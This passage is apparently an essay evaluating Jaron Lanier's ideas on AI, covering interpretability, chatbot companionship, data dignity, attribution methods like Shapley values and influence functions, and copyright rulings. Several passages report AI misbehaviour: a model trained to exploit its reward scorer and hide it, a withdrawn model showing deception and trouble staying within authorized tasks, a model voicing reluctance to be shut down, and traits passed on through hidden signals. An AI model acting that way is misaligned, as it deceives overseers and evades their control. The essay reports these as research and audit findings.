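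In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's internal activity when it flattered users and when it didn't, then took the difference between the averages to get a direction in the model's internal space. How far the activity lay along that direction before an answer began helped predict how flattering the answer would be, and adding or subtracting the direction changed how much the model flattered users. This direction is fairly close to the label Lanier thought was missing.

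It also suggests a way out of his infinite regress. An interpretation of a black box doesn't need a further interpretation if researchers can test it by changing the box and seeing whether the behavior changes as predicted.

Finding a whole hidden objective is harder. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a replication so that others could test their methods on it. Marks and colleagues had planted the objective deliberately, and one that arose by accident might be harder to spot. Searching the training data helped the teams, and Lanier could take some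 encouragement from that, since he has always told engineers to look there.

Boran reports that in 2026 Lanier was still saying that when you open the black box, all that's inside is people. The material certainly came from people, but engineers who examine a model also find structures that help predict what it will do next, and these are often more useful to them than a list of authors.

### Is it good engineering to treat a model as an agent?

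Lanier said that treating inventions as "occult objects" makes for bad engineers. OpenAI's recent practice is some evidence about how engineers work when they treat a model as more than a tool. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, and monitoring of the full record of every agent run, including the model's written reasoning. Engineers don't test ordinary tools such as spreadsheets for deception, and these checks make sense only if they expect that a model might pursue something they didn't intend.

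Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after such checks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. We can't know what the model would have done after release, but a test of coding skill alone would not have revealed these problems. I would call OpenAI's decision to drop the release over them responsible, and treating the model as an agent helped people make it.

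Lanier's own safety idea, a source check that the Foresight Institute describes as inspired by multi-factor authentication, seems less suited to agents. An agent that breaks into a portal may use commands that trace back to innocent manuals, and the harm comes from where it uses them. A developer could use both approaches.

### When people rely on the machine too much

Lanier's account holds up better where people trusted a system too much. In 2014 he predicted that algorithms nobody could check would bring "mass incompetence" and "a rise of nonsense" rather than the killer machines of the Terminator films.

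The gravest recent example is from the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

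If the press reports are right, this was the kind of failure Lanier describes, in which the problem is how people used the system. It supports his view of responsibility more than his preference for calling AI a tool. Nothing in the reports suggests that officers mistook Maven for a creature. People also over-trust things they know to be tools, as drivers do when they follow a navigation app down a closed road, so calling AI a tool might not have helped.

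### Seeing minds in chatbots

Lanier took his old objection to the Turing test further in 2023, when he told UnHerd that there is no logical way to tell whether the machine has become smarter or the judge has become stupider.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) helps distinguish between programs becoming more convincing and people becoming easier to fool. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular human character, judges picked it 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's words into questions, only 23% of the time. If the judges had simply become easier to fool, ELIZA should have done well too, so the difference must come mainly from the programs.

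That doesn't show that GPT-4.5 had a mind, and Lanier can fairly point out that ELIZA fooled nearly a quarter of the judges. In 2000, he forecast that a program would "certainly" win the cash prize in the annual Loebner Prize contest. He was right that programs would become good enough that judges couldn't tell them from people, but the contest last ran in 2019 and never gave out its larger awards for such programs.

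People have long been ready to see minds in programs. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick recalls that Joseph Weizenbaum, the inventor of ELIZA, had a secretary who knew how the program worked but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Gleick's modern example is the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote about his conversations with Claude in May 2026. Dawkins gave it a novel he was writing and found its response so subtle that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He renamed it Claudia and said he would hide any doubts about its consciousness for fear of hurting its feelings.

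Dawkins's reaction is good evidence of how persuasive a chatbot can be, even to a scientist who has read the philosophy of consciousness. It does little to establish whether Claude is conscious, because a model trained on human writing would give such answers either way. Gleick treats belief in its consciousness as a delusion, but ELIZA's simplicity can't settle whether a far more complex system is conscious. Lanier is more careful than either. He says that believing in anyone else's inner experience is a matter of faith, and he recommends placing that faith in people for practical reasons.

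Lanier worries more about what chatbots do to their users. He told UnHerd that something really bad becomes more likely if companies present a chatbot as an intelligent companion that people can date and trust. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *傑倫·拉尼爾警告* (2026) ("Jaron Lanier warns"), he questioned in the fall of 2026 whether chatbots should count as a new species and urged companies to explore versions that aren't addictive. The report draws on foreign coverage without naming the original interview, so his exact words are uncertain. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the conversational form itself erodes users' agency and that developers should build more systems that don't converse.

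AI companions have become common. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. But about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a generation is going mad.

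Lanier gave no date or threshold when he warned that AI could drive people insane, so these figures can't refute the warning. They can't confirm it either, because they show only a correlation. AI companions may make people lonelier, or lonely people may be more likely to try them. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or give companions to a random subset of volunteers and compare them with the rest.

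## Have people been credited and paid for their data?

Lanier's argument for paying people is older than chatbots, and for years his main example was translation. AI researchers tried for about three decades to find a compact program that could translate with the help of two dictionaries, without success. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere did better by matching new text, phrase by phrase, with a huge collection of existing human translations. Because slang and current events keep changing, translation services needed fresh examples. Lanier said in 2014 that the services were scraping these examples every day from millions of translators, who didn't know and weren't paid, and whose incomes were falling.

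Lanier thought the translators' situation was different from ordinary obsolescence. Cars ruined the makers of buggy whips because drivers had no use for whips, but translation software still needed translators. He also didn't accept free online services as payment. People can't save them up, so relying on them is like being a musician who lives from gig to gig and earns nothing on a day when her child is sick.

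Translators have proved less indispensable than he thought. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017), Lample and colleagues trained a system to translate using separate texts in each language and no translated examples. Today's language models learn to translate largely as a by-product of training on general text, so they still depend on people who write, but much less on translators. But the harm he described looks real. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of the translators who responded said they had already lost work to generative AI.

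### How data dignity would work

Data dignity applies the same reasoning to everything a model produces. In The New Yorker, Lanier imagined someone asking for an animated film of their children among talking cats, in the style of an oil painting. Software would work out which painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers had been essential to the result, so that they could get credit and perhaps money. At first it might cover only these few contributors, not the billions of people whose writing merely helped the model with things like grammar. In *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?*, Lanier told the neuroscientist Eagleman (2025) that a chatbot could list the "top twelve" sources of an answer, and the user could ask it to replace one of them.

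A single contributor has little power to negotiate with a company like OpenAI, so in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (Harvard Business Review, 2018), Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl proposed union-like bodies called mediators of individual data, or MIDs, to bargain for their members. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, which both men co-wrote with Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and others, argued that a data union could control access to its members' data, which would make a strike easy to enforce, and could also vouch for the data's quality.

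The same trace would help explain why a chatbot had turned mean or manipulative. Engineers might find that it had picked up the behavior from fan fiction or a soap opera, and adjust the training data. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, Lanier suggests that developers could turn off the influence of malicious, incompetent or useless sources.

Lanier also values credit apart from money. In the magazine Tablet, Lanier (2023) described the Talmud as a model because its page layout shows who wrote each comment, whereas Wikipedia hides its contributors. In a lecture that appears in Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026), he compared AI's erasure of sources to science without citations.

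### Splitting a dollar between two sources

To pay contributors, someone has to decide how much each contributed. One standard method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Suppose a model's output is worth $0.60 if the model is trained on source A alone, $0.20 if it is trained on source B alone, and $1.00 if it is trained on both.

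- If A joins first, A adds $0.60 and B adds the remaining $0.40.
- If B joins first, B adds $0.20 and A adds the remaining $0.80.

Averaged over the two orders, A gets ($0.60 + $0.80)/2 = $0.70 and B gets ($0.40 + $0.20)/2 = $0.30. Each source gets what it would have earned alone plus half of the extra $0.20 from combining them.

The same rule applies to more sources. Suppose the sources are added to the training data one at a time, and a new model is trained after each addition. A source's share is the average change in the value of the model's output when that source is added, taken over every possible order. To calculate the shares exactly, a developer would have to train a separate model on every possible combination of sources. Thirty sources have more than a billion combinations (2^30), and a large language model has many millions of sources, so any real payment system would have to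 estimate the shares.

Shapley values also reward copying. If contributors A and B supply identical data and either copy would do, each gets half the money. If A then posts a second copy under another name, A has two of the three copies and gets two-thirds. Lanier has noticed a related problem. He told Eagleman that a system would have to measure "fungibility" as well as influence, because a million other pictures of an ordinary cat might have served just as well as the one the model used. Lanier's own writing may be easier to trace. Boran reports that Lanier is amused to see chatbots write fluent defenses of data dignity after being trained on so much writing about it.

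### What tracing tools can find

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, avoid retraining. They estimate how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a training example *z* and a measure *f* of the output, such as its log-probability, the estimate is

influence ≈ −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which the model's error on *z* rises fastest as the parameters change, and ∇*f* is the direction in which *f* rises fastest. *H* describes how the total training error curves around the model's current parameters. It has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that would be 10^18 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues called this method a promising way to value data and said Microsoft was pursuing it, but warned that many problems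 remained.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used such approximations on models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a large model's output said it didn't want to be shut down, the most influential passages involved themes such as survival instinct and AIs with humanlike emotions. That is close to the fan-fiction explanation Lanier imagined a few months earlier. But influence was usually spread over many passages, so a list of twelve sources looks rather arbitrary.

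It's also unclear what a payment should reward. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) traced a model's factual answers through more than 160 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text. The passages that most influenced an answer often didn't state the fact, and an ordinary text search was better at finding passages that did. Payment for the date of a battle could therefore go to the historian who wrote it down or to the people whose pages made the model more likely to give that date.

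The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace (2025) uses a simpler method, finding within seconds the long stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the model's trillions of tokens of training data. It can expose copying or show where a phrase might have come from, but a match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase there, and it misses paraphrases. It also requires the full training data, which the institute publishes but most leading AI companies keep secret.

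Even a perfect list of sources might not explain a model's bad behavior, because the training data that caused it can look unrelated. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025), researchers gave a model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to like owls too, provided that both had started from the same base model.

Credit works much better when a chatbot searches the web, because it can keep track of the pages it opens and link to them. Many chatbots now do this. Microsoft helped found a coalition whose Content Credentials standard attaches a record of origin to images and other media. This addresses part of Lanier's complaint that digital information lacks a history. But the record normally identifies the tool that made an image, not the artists whose work trained the tool, and many websites strip it out.

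### What the courts have decided

In the United States, the main question is whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. Judges look especially at whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the original's market.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors and publishers have claimed about 91% of the books. The court gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The first payments, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of November 23, according to the official Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Site.

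The authors' lawyer called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery, but it has little to do with data dignity. Anthropic is paying for how it got the books, and an obscure book earns as much as one that shaped thousands of answers. Alsup also approved of buying printed books, scanning them and training on the scans, so on his reasoning a developer can meet its obligations to an author by buying a secondhand copy of the book.

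Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors had sued Meta for training its models on their books. Meta won on the training claim, but only because the authors offered almost no evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, because a model could flood the market with competing works. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

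Thomson Reuters won a clearer victory on September 29, 2026. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete directly with it. This was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, so no appeals court had yet settled the question for *Bartz* or *Kadrey*.

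The reach of the Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. Ross is disputed. Madigan (2026) gives a reading that is optimistic for rightsholders in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Ross's product found judges' opinions instead of writing new text, and the judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". A court could still rule differently on a chatbot that competes only indirectly with a novelist.

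Lanier's employer, Microsoft, is a defendant in *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*. The Times sued in December 2023, alleging that the companies had copied millions of its articles and that their products sometimes reproduced them almost word for word. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some of the claims but let the main copyright claims go ahead. He did not decide whether training AI models on the articles was fair use.

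German law has no general fair-use doctrine. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine songs, and a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025. The court held that a model that can reproduce lyrics from a simple prompt contains a copy of them, and that the exception for text and data mining doesn't cover such copies. The ruling was open to appeal. The plaintiff matters as much as the result for data dignity, because GEMA already does much of what Lanier wants from a mediator of individual data (MID). It bargains for about 100,000 members and distributes what it collects.

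### Who gets paid, and for what

Companies have also begun to pay without a court order. In 2024, HarperCollins offered some nonfiction authors a deal to license their books for AI training for three years, at $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. Authors could refuse. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft. The same year, OpenAI signed a five-year deal with the newspaper publisher News Corp. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the deal was worth more than $250 million, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology.

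Shutterstock, which sells stock images, shares part of its revenue from AI data sets with the photographers and artists whose work is in them. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers set terms and AI developers pay according to how their systems use the material when answering questions.

Companies also pay people to produce new data. Mercor, one of the largest firms in this market, recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write training tasks and grading rules. It said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour.

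| Arrangement | Who receives the money | For what | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier's design | Influential contributors, through MIDs | Outputs that draw on their work | With each use |
| Anthropic settlement | Authors and publishers | Pirated copies | Once, in installments |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | Author and publisher | Training on a book | Once for three years |
| News Corp and OpenAI | The publisher | Access to its journalism | Over five years |
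| Shutterstock fund | Photographers and artists | Their share of a data set | Every six months |
| Microsoft marketplace | Publishers | Material used in answers | According to use |
| Mercor | Experts | New tasks and grading | By the hour |

Microsoft's marketplace comes closest to ongoing payment. It can do this because it pays for retrieved documents, which are easy to count. But it pays publishers, and a freelance reporter gets a share only if her contract provides for one. Shutterstock pays individual contributors, but for having their pictures in the data set, whether or not the pictures affect a model's output. Mercor's experts are probably the nearest thing to the creative class Lanier hopes for. They are paid well for knowledge that models lack, but they are selling labor and get no royalties when a model uses what they taught it.

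### Did new areas need paid contributors?

The expert market supports part of another claim Lanier made in The New Yorker, that "only through a system like data dignity" could models expand into new frontiers. His example was virtual worlds, which were scarce, and he wanted developers to reward people for making more.

Google DeepMind found a way around the shortage within ten months. *Genie: Generative Interactive Environments* (Bruce et al., 2024) describes a model trained on about 30,000 hours of public internet videos of people playing simple two-dimensional games. The videos didn't record which buttons the players pressed, so the model learned to sort the changes between consecutive frames into eight possible actions. A user could then give the model a picture and choose actions one at a time, and it would generate the frame that followed each action.

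Its successor Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a text prompt into a three-dimensional world that a user can explore in real time, at 24 frames a second, for a few minutes before it loses consistency. These worlds are still much more limited than a good video game. Lanier had predicted that a lack of virtual worlds would hold models back until contributors had an incentive, but DeepMind used recordings that players had posted for other reasons. He could correctly say that people made the games and the videos, but he was wrong to say "only". The weaker claim that developers will often have to pay for data nobody has already written down has held up well.

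### Could anyone live on it?

The most common objection to data dignity is that the average payment would be tiny. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year and divided all of it among a billion people, each would get $50 a year. OpenAI also runs at a large loss, so it has no profit to share.

Lanier once estimated in a New York Times opinion piece that a household of four could get around $20,000 for its data, according to Technology Liberation Front's *How do you value data?* (2019). The blog, which opposes most regulation of technology, described this as much too high and noted that Facebook's revenue per user in the United States and Canada was about $112 a year, or about $448 for a family of four.

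A year earlier, Porter (2018) had reported in a New York Times column that the same sum was based on two assumptions, that AI would make up 10% of the economy and that the big data companies would pay out two-thirds of their income for data. The arithmetic is roughly right. A tenth of US output in 2018 was about $2 trillion, and two-thirds of that would have been about $16,000 for every four Americans. But the assumptions describe an AI industry that is many times larger than today's OpenAI and that pays most of its income to the public.

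Lanier answers by pointing to new kinds of work rather than the average payment. He conceded to Eagleman that someone whose picture of a shoe ends up in an image might get much less than a nickel, but he hopes new kinds of work will appear. He imagined people getting rich by supplying data for a machine that adapts the human body to fly around in open space. This is a reasonable reply to the arithmetic, but it changes who benefits. The proposal was once supposed to bring an ordinary household thousands of dollars, whereas now most people would get very little and a few would get a career.

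Small payments may not bring in much more data either. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues studied a Microsoft program that gave people loyalty points for searching with Bing, and estimated that the reward had very little effect on how much active users searched. They took this as a sign that big platforms have the power to underpay. It also suggests that paying more for ordinary searches wouldn't produce many more of them, so the case for paying more has to rest on fairness.

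Licensing also tends to favor large rightsholders, because a company can sign one contract with News Corp far more cheaply than a million contracts with bloggers. MIDs are Lanier's solution, and GEMA shows that the model can work for songwriters. It's harder to see who would organize people who write forum posts and product reviews, often anonymously and with no catalog to withhold.

Models may also come to need less human data. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023), Microsoft's own researchers described training a small programming model partly on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Reinforcement learning against automatic checkers further reduces the need in fields such as mathematics. Lanier can fairly reply that GPT-3.5 had learned from people, but a payment system would then have to trace influence through two models, and tracing it through one isn't yet reliable.

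He has never claimed that data dignity would solve everything. In The New Yorker he doubted that it "could ever grow enough to sustain all of society", and added that no other economic principle would be complete either. He still rejects universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he thinks it would create a dependent class and bad actors would try to seize control of the system. The Foresight Institute summarizes his current view as a preference for a "creativity economy" over a basic income he considers unstable. His worry about who would control the payments is serious. But if AI puts large numbers of people out of work, those who can't live on income from their data will need money from somewhere else, and his own doubt implies that there could be many of them.
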